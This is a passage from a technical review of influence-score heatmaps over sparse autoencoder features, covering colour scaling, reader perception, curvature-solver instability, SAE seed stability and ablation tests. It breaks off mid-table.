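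A heatmap can highlight the right token but mislabel the feature that fired there. Ronge and colleagues found that a late-layer feature labelled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral without mentioning a coffin, using words such as "casket" instead.

### Checking a given feature

A quick first check uses only the model's weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares a feature's encoder direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. If one token matches far better than the rest, the feature probably responds to that token. A weak match is less informative in a middle layer, because the model has transformed the embeddings by then. Cho and colleagues found that even single-token features align less well with embeddings in deeper layers.

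The next step is to run the coloured token alone, after the start marker, and compare the feature's activation with its value in the training example. If the values are similar, the token is enough to make the feature fire. If the feature doesn't fire, it needs context, and short test phrases can help identify what context it needs. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an automated version of this search. One feature had zero activation on every token in an initial scan, then fired on some of the same tokens when "Despite" came before them.

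The most useful test of a heatmap keeps the coloured token and changes the words before it, as in "coffee from Africa" and "zebras from Africa". If feature 1338 fires on "sky" in the star example, one could replace "Earth" or "rotating" and measure the activation on "sky" again. One could also replace "sky" with "room" and leave the earlier words alone. If each change alone switches the feature off, the feature needs the combination, and colouring one word will always show only part of what made it fire. When a text has too many words to try, tracing the activation backwards can suggest which to replace first.

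Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied a similar approach on a larger scale. They took features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and inserted the tokens or short phrases that most strongly activated each feature into unrelated passages. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features responded at least weakly, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For a sample of the rest, another language model wrote non-reasoning text that switched the feature on and paraphrases of reasoning that switched it off. None of the 248 features they tested this way reliably tracked reasoning.

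The share of features that needed context varied from 10 to 55 per cent, so each SAE needs its own test. In the model where Ma and colleagues compared all layers, activations were least concentrated on particular tokens in the middle layers, from which Yu and colleagues choose their SAE.

These tests identify what made a feature fire, but not what made the training example influential. To connect the two, one would replace the suspected word in the training example, recompute $P$ and check whether the feature's influence changes. Each replacement would take little computation once the test question's vector $s$ is available.

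## Normalisation and colour

Yu and colleagues give each token a single colour, so they have to condense a large table of scores. For a training example of 60 tokens, an SAE with 256 active features at each position can produce 15,360 nonzero scores. The heatmap reduces these to one hue per token, which marks the dominant feature, and one intensity, which shows the size of that feature's score after rescaling within the sentence. Selecting one feature and rescaling its score both discard information.

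### One hue per token

Suppose three features contribute 5, 4.9 and 4.8 to the score of "axis". The word takes the hue of the first feature, which supplies only 34 per cent of the 14.7 total, and the map does not show the other two. If the second contribution rose by 0.2, the hue would change even though the total would barely change. A reader comparing the two maps could mistake this for a change in what the model had learned.

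It is also unclear what the intensity measures. The rule of activation times influence seems to mean the dominant feature's score, which is 5 for "axis", but a figure caption describes the intensity as "per-token influence", which could mean the total of 14.7. If "sky" had a single contribution of 6, its colour would be stronger than that of "axis" under the first reading, but less than half as strong under the second. Totals can also hide opposing contributions, since 5 and −5 would leave a word with no colour.

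Yu and colleagues partly solve this with an interactive map that lets readers hover over a feature to see its tokens. They also print a separate map for feature 1338. A single-feature map needs only one hue, and its intensity has only one meaning. A combined map on paper could be improved simply by leaving a token grey unless one feature supplies at least half of its total.

### Scaling within a sentence

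Yu and colleagues say that they normalise scores per sentence, but they do not give a formula. The simplest method divides every score in a sentence by the largest one. In a sentence with scores of 8, 4 and 1, the tokens then get 100, 50 and 12.5 per cent of full colour. Scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 produce the same colours, so a training example with almost no influence can look as vivid as the most influential one.

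Another common method subtracts the smallest score and then divides by the range. This exaggerates small differences. Scores of 8, 7.9 and 7.8 become 100, 50 and 0 per cent, so the third word looks irrelevant although it scored almost as high as the first.

Scaling matters most when readers compare two maps. Yu and colleagues made such a comparison using a test question about why frilled sharks and angler fish count as deep-sea animals. The most influential training example mentioned angler fish among its answer options, and its colours were spread across the whole text. When they added a short rationale to this example and recomputed the influence, the colour concentrated on "outside of the ocean", "angler fish" and "shark". They concluded that the added reasoning had sharpened the influence.

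Scaling each map to its highest score could produce the same picture on its own. Suppose four words in the original example score 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. Their intensities are 100, 90, 75 and 60 per cent, so the map looks diffuse. If a phrase in the added rationale scores 10 and the original scores stay the same, the four words fade to 20, 18, 15 and 12 per cent, and the map looks sharper. Drawing both versions on one scale would show whether the original words' scores had fallen.

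### Outliers and signs

A single extreme score can make the rest of a map look empty. If one token scores 100, perhaps because it is the marker at the start of the text, a word that scores 8 gets only 8 per cent of full colour. If leaving out the marker does not fix this, a common solution is to limit the range of the colour scale.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe this with two settings, $p_0$ and $p_1$. Scores up to $p_0$ get no colour, scores above $p_1$ get full colour, and a score $s$ in between gets the intensity

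$$c = \frac{s - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}$$

With $p_0 = 0$ and $p_1 = 10$, the word with a score of 8 rises to 80 per cent, but scores of 10 and 100 now look the same, so the legend should label full colour as "10 or more". Taking square roots instead would keep those two scores distinct and give the word 28 per cent, but a score four times as large would look only twice as strong.

Zhao and colleagues tested how such settings affect what people see in heatmaps over photographs. They showed 90 people the same map under nine settings at once and asked which versions faithfully captured an outlined object. A third of the participants saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines and a third saw on-or-off masks. For one map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted three of the nine masks. People were more willing to accept maps that covered too much of an object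 than maps that covered too little. Someone who adjusts a heatmap until it looks right may therefore choose settings that colour too much, though the study did not include coloured text.

A heatmap needs a rule for displaying negative scores. If colour intensity shows only the size of a score, a word that helped the answer (+5) looks the same as one that hurt it (−5). If the map sets negative scores to zero, words that hurt the answer look as if they had no influence. Yu and colleagues do not specify which method they use.

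Heatmaps of signed scores usually use one hue for positive scores, another for negative scores and white for zero. White has to stay at zero. If a program stretches the palette evenly over scores from −2 to 8, white falls at 3, and a word with a score of +1 gets the negative colour. Yu and colleagues already use hue to identify features, so they would need another way to show the sign, such as underlining or separate maps for positive and negative scores.

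### Choosing a scale

The right scale depends on what the reader wants to compare. The table applies four scaling rules to the two sentences, one with scores of 8, 4 and 1 and the other with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Divide each score by | Stronger sentence | Weaker sentence | Question it suits | Legend should state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score in the sentence | 100, 50, 12.5% | 100, 50, 12.5% | Which words in this text score highest? | The largest score |
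| Sum of scores in the sentence | 62, 31, 8% | 62, 31, 8% | What share of the total falls on each word? | The sum and the number of tokens |
| A fixed value for all examples, here 8 | 100, 50, 12.5% | 10, 5, 1.25% | Which examples and words have more influence? | The value, and how many tokens exceed it |
| Largest score of each feature | Depends on the features | Depends on the features | Where does one feature contribute most? | Each feature's largest score |

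Dividing each token's score by the sum of the scores makes long texts look pale. If every token has the same score, each gets an intensity of 10 per cent in a text of ten tokens but only 1 per cent in a text of a hundred. If the scores have mixed signs, the divisor has to be the sum of their absolute values. Scores of 5, −4.9 and 0.1 add up to only 0.2, and dividing by that would give the first token an intensity of 2,500 per cent.

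A fixed scale is the only one of the four that lets readers compare influence across training examples. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used one for input attribution, dividing every score by 0.405, the largest in its data, so that colours meant the same thing in every sentence. However, a fixed scale leaves examples with little influence almost blank. A good compromise for influence maps would be to scale each example by its own maximum and print its total influence beside it.

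Scaling each feature by its own maximum suits maps of a single feature, such as the one for feature 1338. It also stops pooled scores from depending on how the SAE scales each feature's activations. But it is misleading in a combined map, because a feature with a maximum of 0.5 would reach the same full colour as one with a maximum of 8, and could become the dominant feature on a word where its actual contribution is tiny.

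Whatever the scale, the legend should also state whether the scores are pooled or position-wise, what the hue means, how the map treats negative scores and which tokens it leaves out. Without this information, two research groups could publish different-looking maps of identical scores.

### Dictionary size

Some choices, such as the size of the SAE, affect the heatmap before any scores are calculated. Yu and colleagues chose a small SAE partly to make their heatmaps denser. Much of this density comes from the larger share of features active at each position. With 2,048 features, of which 256 are active at each position, the average feature fires on 12.5 per cent of tokens, or seven or eight tokens in a text of 60. With 16,384 features and the same number active, the average falls to 1.6 per cent, or about one token.

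A feature that colours a whole phrase may therefore reflect the size of the SAE as much as how the model learned from the phrase. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between dictionary size and heatmap interpretability, which they leave to future work. They used larger SAEs for some exploratory maps, to look for finer-grained concepts. Drawing the same training example with both sizes would be a useful check, because the choice of dictionary is less likely to explain the colour of a word that stands out in both maps.

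### Prompts and answers

Fixed instructions can also be strongly coloured. If every example contains the words "answer the question", those words contribute to the gradients of both the training and the test example, so they can score highly while revealing little about either. For GQA, a set of questions about images, Yao and colleagues therefore used only the original question, explaining that repeated boilerplate can "absorb attribution mass".

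Yao and colleagues did not do this for their other two datasets. Every photograph in VizWiz comes with the prompt "Generate an accurate caption for this image", and the questions about the chest X-rays in CheXpert differ only in the name of the medical finding. Colour on these repeated words deserves little weight. The paper does not compare maps with and without a fixed prompt, so the size of the effect of a fixed prompt is unknown.

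Hiding the prompt in a finished map does not change the scores of the other tokens, but removing it before training can. Suppose the prompt token "caption" scores 6 and "bottle" scores 3. Hiding "caption" before scaling raises "bottle" from 50 to 100 per cent of the maximum, but its score is still 3. Training without the prompt produces a different model, in which "bottle" may have a different score.

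Yao and colleagues also lengthened the answers, partly to provide more meaningful text for attribution. In GQA, the model learns to give a short answer followed by a full sentence, and in CheXpert, an answer letter followed by the summary from a radiology report. If the loss covers all of this text, the influence score does too. A word in a training report could then have a strong colour because it helped the model phrase a summary, even if it didn't help with the diagnosis.

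### Balancing images and text

In a model that takes in images, most tokens are image patches. They make up about 78 per cent of a CheXpert sequence and 93 per cent of a VizWiz sequence. Yao and colleagues corrected for this imbalance in two ways to test whether it distorts their influence scores.

Yao and colleagues' first correction changed the curvature approximation. EK-FAC estimates curvature from statistics gathered over tokens, so image patches supply most of the data. The correction reweighted the tokens to give images and text equal total weight, which in a typical VizWiz sequence means counting each text token about 13 times as heavily as each patch. This made the ranking worse at finding the features that the captions depended on. Yao and colleagues tested each ranking by removing its 200 highest-scoring features and measuring the fall in CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption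 matches captions written by people. CIDEr fell by 91.3 per cent without reweighting, 85.6 per cent with the correction at half strength and 77.8 per cent at full strength.

For the second correction, Yao and colleagues kept the curvature unchanged and summed the influence from image positions and text positions separately, which gave two vectors with one number per feature. They rescaled both vectors to the same length, averaged them and restored the original overall length. Over 60 VizWiz test examples, the new ranking of training examples had a correlation of 0.994 with the old one, and the top-ranked example was the same in both rankings every time.

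The likely reason is that images and text activate many of the same features. Of the 8,192 features in the SAE, 7,599 were active in both. The vector from text positions alone pointed in nearly the same direction as the full vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.944. The vector from image positions alone had a cosine similarity of 0.916 with the full vector.

Scaling every training example's vector to the same length would hide how strongly each example affects the prediction, so Yao and colleagues restored the vector's length. Scaling a heatmap by its own maximum hides the same information.

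These tests concern the ranking of features and training examples, so they do not show how to colour an image and its caption together. Suppose that 93 patches score 0.1 each and seven words score 1 each. The patches hold 57 per cent of the total, but on a shared scale they look almost blank. If the image and the text have separate scales, every patch and every word gets full colour, although a word scores ten times as much as a patch. Either scale is valid, but the legend has to state which one is used and should give the total for each part.

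### How people read coloured words

Readers also introduce distortions when they interpret a heatmap. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short English reviews with words coloured in shades of red. Participants rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers assigned the shades at random to separate the effect of the colour from that of the word.

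Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings. But at the same colour strength, longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, so "rotating" would tend to look more important than "sky" in the same shade. Schuff and colleagues suggest this is because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually during the experiment. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment also got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed the model's supposed reasoning with their own.

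A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and drift. A third, with 60 people and real attribution scores instead of random ones, confirmed only the effect of word length.

In both English studies, a word's rating depended on how its colour ranked within the sentence as well as on the colour itself. Readers may therefore judge colours relative to the rest of a sentence even when the map uses a fixed scale. Some participants also treated very pale words as if they had no colour, so readers may ignore a word that an outlier has scaled down to 8 per cent.

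Jacovi and colleagues found that the colour of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. They repeated the experiment on 150 Wikipedia sentences, with random colours for 64 people and real attribution scores for 36. The effect of word length appeared again in both groups. With random colours, a word of moderate intensity seemed more important if the word before it had a stronger colour and belonged to the same phrase, as "New" does in "New York". It seemed less important if a neighbouring word outside the phrase had a stronger colour. With real scores, the clearest effect came from the following word instead, so the direction of the influence is not settled.

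Influence heatmaps often colour whole phrases, such as "Earth rotating on its axis", and a reader may take the strongest colour to apply to the whole phrase. Giving each phrase a single score, as Yao and colleagues do, avoids implying that differences between its words are easy to interpret, but longer phrases still stand out more because they cover a larger area.

The choice of palette also affects some readers more than others. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested three palettes for image heatmaps with 455 people, of whom 78 reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. With every palette, those 78 were less confident than the other participants and found the task harder. Cividis, a palette designed for colour-blind readers, did not help. The gap in confidence between the groups had an effect size of 0.46 with Cividis and 0.30 with a standard blue-white-red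 palette. Accuracy did not differ between palettes, but it was close to chance with all three, so the task was probably too hard to reveal a difference.

All three palettes use colour to show amounts. Yu and colleagues also use hue to identify features, which may be harder for colour-blind readers because a red feature and a green one can look the same. Printing the feature's number next to the word would avoid this.

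Bar charts solve some of these problems. In their third study, Schuff and colleagues also placed a small bar by each word instead of colouring it. The effect of word length disappeared, but the effect of rank within the sentence remained. They also tried adjusting the colours to cancel the biases that their statistical model predicted. This removed the drift over time but introduced a different bias for word length.

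Readers may not like bars, however. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) studied medical documents in which highlights marked the words a model had attended to. Participants found bars less useful than other styles for every type of article. For systematic reviews, they gave bars an average helpfulness rating of 1.75, against 2.58 for coloured backgrounds. An interactive influence map could use background colour for the overview and show a bar with the unscaled score when the reader points at a word.

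## How stable the scores behind the colours are

A heatmap can change even when the training example it describes stays the same. Every score depends on $s = H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$, the curvature-corrected test gradient, and on the SAE that supplies the features. Researchers can only approximate $s$, and training the SAE again gives different features. Doubling $s$ doubles every score and leaves the rescaled colours unchanged, but a change in its direction can alter the ranking of training examples, the dominant features and the signs of the scores.

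### Solving for the curvature correction

Yu and colleagues find $s$ by conjugate gradient, an iterative method that never has to build the Hessian. It starts from $v = 0$ and searches for the lowest point of

$$q(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}v^{\top}Hv - g_{\text{test}}^{\top}v$$

At that point the slope is zero, so $Hv = g_{\text{test}}$ and $v$ is the required $s$. Each iteration picks a direction $p$ and moves to the lowest point along it.

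Suppose the Hessian has curvatures of 1 and 0.01 in two directions, and the test gradient is $(1, 1)$. The solver is at $(1.98, 1.98)$ after one iteration and reaches the exact answer, $(1, 100)$, after two. Two training examples with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have an influence of −1.98 after the first iteration, but their scores are −1 and −100 after the second. Stopping early can therefore change a ranking even when the solver is working correctly, because the flattest directions have the largest effect on the score and often take the longest to resolve.

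Negative curvature causes a worse problem. If $p^{\top}Hp$ is negative, $q$ falls without limit along $p$, so a standard solver stops and returns its current estimate. If the second curvature is −0.01 instead of 0.01, the solver stops at $(2.02, 2.02)$, although the equation's solution is $(1, -100)$. The second training example then scores −2.02 instead of the +100 the formula gives.

Yu and colleagues allow the solver 20 iterations. When they estimated the Hessian from batches of four or fewer examples, noise gave the estimate negative curvature in some directions, and a large fraction of the influence scores collapsed to nearly zero. This is probably because the solver starts at zero, so every score is zero if it stops on its first step. They settled on batches of eight, which is still a small sample of the roughly 5,000 OpenBookQA training examples. Their damping of 0.001 is too small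 to rule out negative curvature, since it raises a curvature of −0.01 only to −0.009.

Yao and colleagues tried the same kind of solver on their image-and-text models and found the Hessian strongly indefinite, with substantial positive and negative curvature. The largest absolute influence was 0.19 after 10 iterations, 0.35 after 40 and 3.31 after 160. Rescaling a heatmap would hide that growth but not the change in ranking. None of the ten most influential training examples after 10 iterations was still in the top ten after 160.

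More damping would stabilise the solver. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) chooses the damping and step size together so that a simpler iterative solver is sure to converge. But damping replaces the curvature with a constant, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the score reduces to plain gradient similarity as the damping grows.

### A stable score that ignores curvature

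Yao and colleagues met this problem with another approximation, the empirical Fisher. It replaces the Hessian with an average built from the gradients of $m$ training examples:

$$F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

$F$ has no negative curvature, and inverting it with damping takes little computation. But its curvature is nonzero in at most $m$ directions, so in every other direction the correction just divides the test gradient by the damping constant.

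The sample contained 32 examples, in a space of about 600 million parameters. Their gradients were almost perpendicular to each other, with an average cosine similarity of −0.002, so they shared no directions that a small sample could capture. Doubling the number of examples increased the fraction of the gradient they covered by a factor of only about 1.3.

The corrected and uncorrected test gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.987, an angle of about nine degrees. Removing everything in the 32 known directions would give this similarity if those directions held only 2.6 per cent of the gradient's squared length. The influence score was therefore close to a comparison of raw gradients. Koh and Liang made this kind of comparison when they left out the Hessian, and every image with the same label looked helpful.

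The usual checks did not reveal this. The solver's relative error was about one in a million, and rankings from separate sets of 32 examples had a correlation of 0.993. The rankings agreed because the curvature estimate hardly affected them. Getting the same heatmap from a repeated influence calculation is therefore weak evidence that the heatmap is right. It is also useful to compare $s$ with the uncorrected gradient.

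### What EK-FAC changes

Yao and colleagues also tried the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature, but the solver's error did not fall reliably even with heavy damping. They chose EK-FAC, which needs no iterative solver. It uses two small matrices for each layer, one computed from the vectors entering the layer and the other from the gradients at its output. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, each matrix has about 4 million entries, while the layer's full curvature block has about 18 trillion. The eigenvectors of the two small matrices together give a set of directions for the whole layer. EK-FAC expresses the gradient in those directions, divides each component by its estimated curvature plus the damping, and converts the result back to the original coordinates.

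EK-FAC requires no choice of iteration count, and its estimated curvatures cannot be negative. Its two matrices also cover far more directions than 32 whole-example gradients can. In small tests where Yao and colleagues could build the target curvature in full, EK-FAC's results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the exact ones. They do not report how far EK-FAC turns the test gradient in the full models, which is the measurement that revealed the empirical Fisher's weakness.

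EK-FAC gains this stability by leaving out information. Its first step replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which, according to *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), may remove useful information along with the instability. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that EK-FAC also treats gradients in different layers as uncorrelated and usually estimates curvature from a single sampled label per input. Grosse and colleagues sample the labels from the model, whereas *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the real ones, on the grounds that the influence formula is derived from the real training loss.

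### What follows for the text heatmaps

These failures do not show that the earlier heatmaps are wrong, since Yu and colleagues studied smaller, text-only models, whose Hessians may be easier to work with. But they capped the iterations at 20, within the range where Yao and colleagues saw the largest influence nearly double. They do not report how their rankings change with more iterations, so the sentence about moving stars might not stay in first place.

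This would be easy to check, since 160 iterations would take about 13 seconds per test question at the speed Yu and colleagues report for Llama. If the top examples and the signs of their main features stay the same from 20 to 160 iterations, the colours are probably not an artefact of the solver. Yu and colleagues' ablation tests are somewhat reassuring, because removing highly ranked features changes answers more than removing others. But those tests average influence over many training examples, so they cannot confirm the rank of any one sentence.

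### Whether top-ranked examples are relevant

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores can identify training examples known to matter. They picked a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every training sentence that their filters identified as having it. They trained one GPT-2-style model on all the data and a second on the filtered data. For the main analysis, they kept only test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences had presumably made the difference on these items, so a good influence score should rank them highly.

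The filters worked well for grammar. In the largest models, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, fell from 86 to 54 per cent, close to chance. Facts were harder to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four points, which left 52 usable facts in one corpus and 261 in another.

The researchers compared three scores: plain gradient similarity; TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients; and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction. The table gives the best result for each property.

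| Property | Example | Top-10 sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | A city and its country | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | A city and its country | up to 26% |

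Among the influence methods, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. This supports including curvature. But BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by shared words, found reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on questions.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, as "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 19 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both entities in the fact, and 66 per cent mentioned only one. A heatmap of a sentence that mentions only one might colour "Paris" correctly even though the sentence never connects Paris with France.

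These figures are also somewhat optimistic for heatmaps. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version of a test sentence minus their influence on an incorrect version. Using the correct version alone, as Yu and colleagues do with a test question, was not enough for reflexives or for words that need a negative. Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed per model size and did not score features or tokens.

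*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports a more favourable result for large groups. It compared removing the 60,000 sentences that EK-FAC ranked highest, not counting direct examples of a grammatical pattern, with removing a matched random group. Removing the top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy more in all five models, which had different starting points. A ranking can therefore be useful for picking out large groups even when its first ten places are unreliable, but a heatmap usually shows one of those ten.

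### The model with the SAE inserted

The scores also depend on how well the SAE preserves the model's behaviour. In Yu and colleagues' tests, inserting the SAE lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA by 2.4 points in Llama and 0.8 in Qwen. These are small net losses, but more answers may have changed. If the SAE made ten right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right on a hundred questions, accuracy would fall by only two points. Before drawing a heatmap, one should check that the model gives the same answer to that question, with similar confidence, when the SAE is in place.

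Inserting the SAE also weakens the justification for the influence formula, whose derivation assumes that the average training loss has zero gradient at the model's parameters. Fine-tuning brought that gradient close to zero with the model's original hidden states, but it is probably further from zero when the SAE's reconstructions replace them.

A poor choice of layer can undo the gains from fine-tuning. With the SAE at layer 12, the Gemma model answered 33.2 per cent of questions about images correctly, compared with 40.2 per cent before fine-tuning. A heatmap from that layer would trace the influence of fine-tuning data on a model that no longer showed any benefit from that data.

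Yu and colleagues tested many layers and usually found a band of neighbouring middle layers where the loss of accuracy was small. The best layer shifted by several positions between models and datasets. The choice of layer mattered less with larger SAEs and more when fewer features were allowed to be active. The paper gives the chosen Llama layer as 11 in the main text but as 10 in the appendix that compares depths. Drawing the same heatmap at both layers would show whether the difference matters, since a word that stands out at only one of two equally good layers deserves less trust.

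### What low correlation shows

To support their use of SAE features, both Yu and colleagues and Yao and colleagues measured how weakly the features' activations correlate.

| Representation | Pairs with absolute correlation below 0.1 | Mean absolute correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: hidden states | 2.0% | 0.824 |
| Text embeddings | 64.9% | 0.121 |
| SAE with 2,048 features | 75.43% | 0.095 |
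| SAE with 16,384 features | 98.67% | 0.008 |
| Yao and colleagues: hidden states | 20.8% | 0.280 |
| SAE with 8,192 features | 99.5% | 0.002 |

Yu and colleagues report 28.9 per cent for hidden states in a second comparison, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Yao and colleagues penalised correlation while training their SAE, which partly guaranteed a low value.

A random code, which contains no information about the text, would do even better on this test. Suppose that each of 16,384 features fires at one in 64 positions, chosen at random, which matches an SAE with 256 active features per position. Over 10,000 positions, chance would produce correlations of around 0.01, so almost every pair would pass and the code would score almost 100 per cent.

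Sparsity also makes the threshold easier to pass. Two features that only switch on or off and never fire together are clearly dependent, because one being on means the other is off. They fail the test if each fires on one position in eight, the average rate in the smaller SAE, because their correlation is −0.14. At the larger SAE's rate of one position in 64, the correlation is −0.016 and they pass. Part of the rise from 75 to 99 per cent may therefore come from features firing less often.

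Features that never fire could also inflate the figure, if the calculation counts their correlation with every other feature as zero. In a baseline SAE that Yao and colleagues trained on Gemma, 5,759 of 8,192 features never fired on the evaluation examples, so about 91 per cent of all pairs would include at least one of them. Unused features cannot explain the 99.5 per cent in the table, because the SAE behind that result had only 36 of them. Yu and colleagues do not report how many features were unused in their SAE.

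Even truly uncorrelated features can depend on each other causally. Correlation describes which features fire together in a set of texts, while causal independence means that changing one feature does not alter the effect of another. If the training gradient contains the product of two activations, each feature's effect depends on the other's value, even if the two rarely fire together.

A better baseline would be an SAE whose encoder or decoder stays at or near its random starting values. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared such SAEs with fully trained ones. The fully trained SAEs reconstructed hidden states significantly better in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better at causal editing, which changes a model's output through its features, in only 20 of 30. With three runs per SAE, though, the tests could easily miss small differences. Nobody has yet reported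 influence heatmaps from these partly random SAEs. If they also highlighted sensible phrases, the sensible highlighting in published maps would be weak evidence that those maps can be trusted.

### Different seeds, different features

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed gives a different set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE. Two SAEs trained on a small Pythia model, each with 32,768 features, shared 42 per cent of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30 per cent.

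Features without a counterpart in the other SAE can still look meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description predicted its activity well, but its closest match there responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. So a clear label is not evidence that a feature would reappear in another SAE.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10 per cent in almost none. Stability looks higher here than in Paulo and Belrose's results partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The unstable features fired less often, tended to respond to spelling or punctuation, and mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing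 four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), matches between seeds also fell as SAEs grew, from 91.8 per cent with 512 features to 87.0 per cent with 4,096 and 54.5 per cent with 32,768. The small SAE that Yu and colleagues chose for OpenBookQA may therefore be more reproducible than their large one, despite its worse correlation figures. However, the two seed studies that varied the number of active features both found that TopK SAEs became less stable when more were allowed, and Yu and colleagues allow 256. Yu and colleagues also had far less training data than the billion tokens Gerasimov and colleagues used for each SAE. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, but neither heatmap paper does so.

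Some of this instability may not affect a heatmap. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs spanned much the same region of the hidden state but divided it up differently. Suppose part of a hidden state is $(2, 2)$. One SAE might rebuild it from two features along the axes, each with activation 2, and another from a single diagonal feature with activation 2.83. If the derivative of $P$ with respect to that part is $(-1, 0)$, the position-wise scores are 2 and 0 in the first SAE and 2 in the second, so the total is 2 in both.

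This holds in general. At any position, the position-wise scores of all features add up to

$$\sum_j A_{tj} = -(\hat{x}_t - b_{\text{pre}})^{\top}\frac{\partial P}{\partial \hat{x}_t}$$

which depends on the reconstruction and the offset but not on how the SAE divides the reconstruction into features. The pooled projection lacks this property. If this were the only position in the text, the pooled totals would be 4 for the first SAE and 5.66 for the second. A map that colours each token by its total position-wise score should therefore survive a change of seed better than one that colours it by its dominant feature. The hue is the fragile part, and the number 1338 means nothing in another SAE.

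Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Automatic labelling could still give these features high scores, but few reappeared across seeds. Training a second SAE and keeping only the features that have a match in it would catch a failure that inspecting the heatmap could miss.

### Features near the cutoff

In a TopK SAE, a small change in a hidden state can switch features on and off. Suppose $k = 2$, so the SAE keeps only the two highest raw scores, and three features score 2.10, 1.60 and 1.59. The third has an activation of zero, so it has no influence and gets no colour. If its raw score rises to 1.61, its activation jumps from 0 to 1.61 and the second feature's activation drops to zero.

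Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often changing one feature's activation changes which features the SAE at the next layer selects. Setting the feature to zero changed the selection in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, and reducing its activation by a tenth changed it in 19 to 25 per cent. In one pair of SAEs, predicting the new activations from derivatives while keeping the old selection gave a median relative error of 0.739. Selecting again from the predicted raw scores cut the error to 0.121.

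The influence methods insert only one SAE, with no second selection above it, so the error of 0.739 does not apply to their scores. The cutoff matters when comparing two heatmaps, for example after replacing a word in a training example or retraining the SAE. When Li translated the links between features from one seed to another, the translation recovered 85 per cent of their squared size using every feature in the second SAE, but only 47 per cent using just the features that SAE had selected. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff.

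Such a switch may correspond to little change inside the language model. When Li put predicted activations back into the model in a test on verb agreement, the more accurate ones gave a worse estimate of the change in its output than the less accurate ones. The features that entered and left the TopK selection had exaggerated the change, and in the real model a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. A word can therefore change hue, or lose its colour, while the model's internal state barely changes. Comparing the raw scores before TopK shows whether the evidence for a feature disappeared or its score only fell from 1.60 to 1.59.

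## What ablation and retraining tests have shown

The most direct test of a heatmap would be to change the coloured words in the training data and retrain. If those words mattered, the model should then behave differently. So far, researchers have switched off SAE features, sometimes only at selected positions, and removed whole training examples before retraining.

### Removing features and keeping features

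Yu and colleagues tested their feature rankings by ablation, setting chosen features to zero and measuring how the model's output changed. For each test question, they averaged each feature's influence over the retained training examples and ranked the features by this average. They set only the top $k$ features to zero in the necessity test and kept only the top $k$ in the sufficiency test. They repeated both tests with features ranked instead by activation strength, firing frequency, or random order.

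On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice set, removing the features with the most influence did the most damage in both the Llama and the Qwen model. Keeping only those features preserved more of the original answers than the other rankings did at every $k$. Yu and colleagues plot these comparisons without printing the values, but they do give figures for the influence ranking at two layers of the Llama model:

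| Features removed | Answers changed, layer 10 | Answers changed, layer 13 | Rise in loss, layer 10 | Rise in loss, layer 13 |
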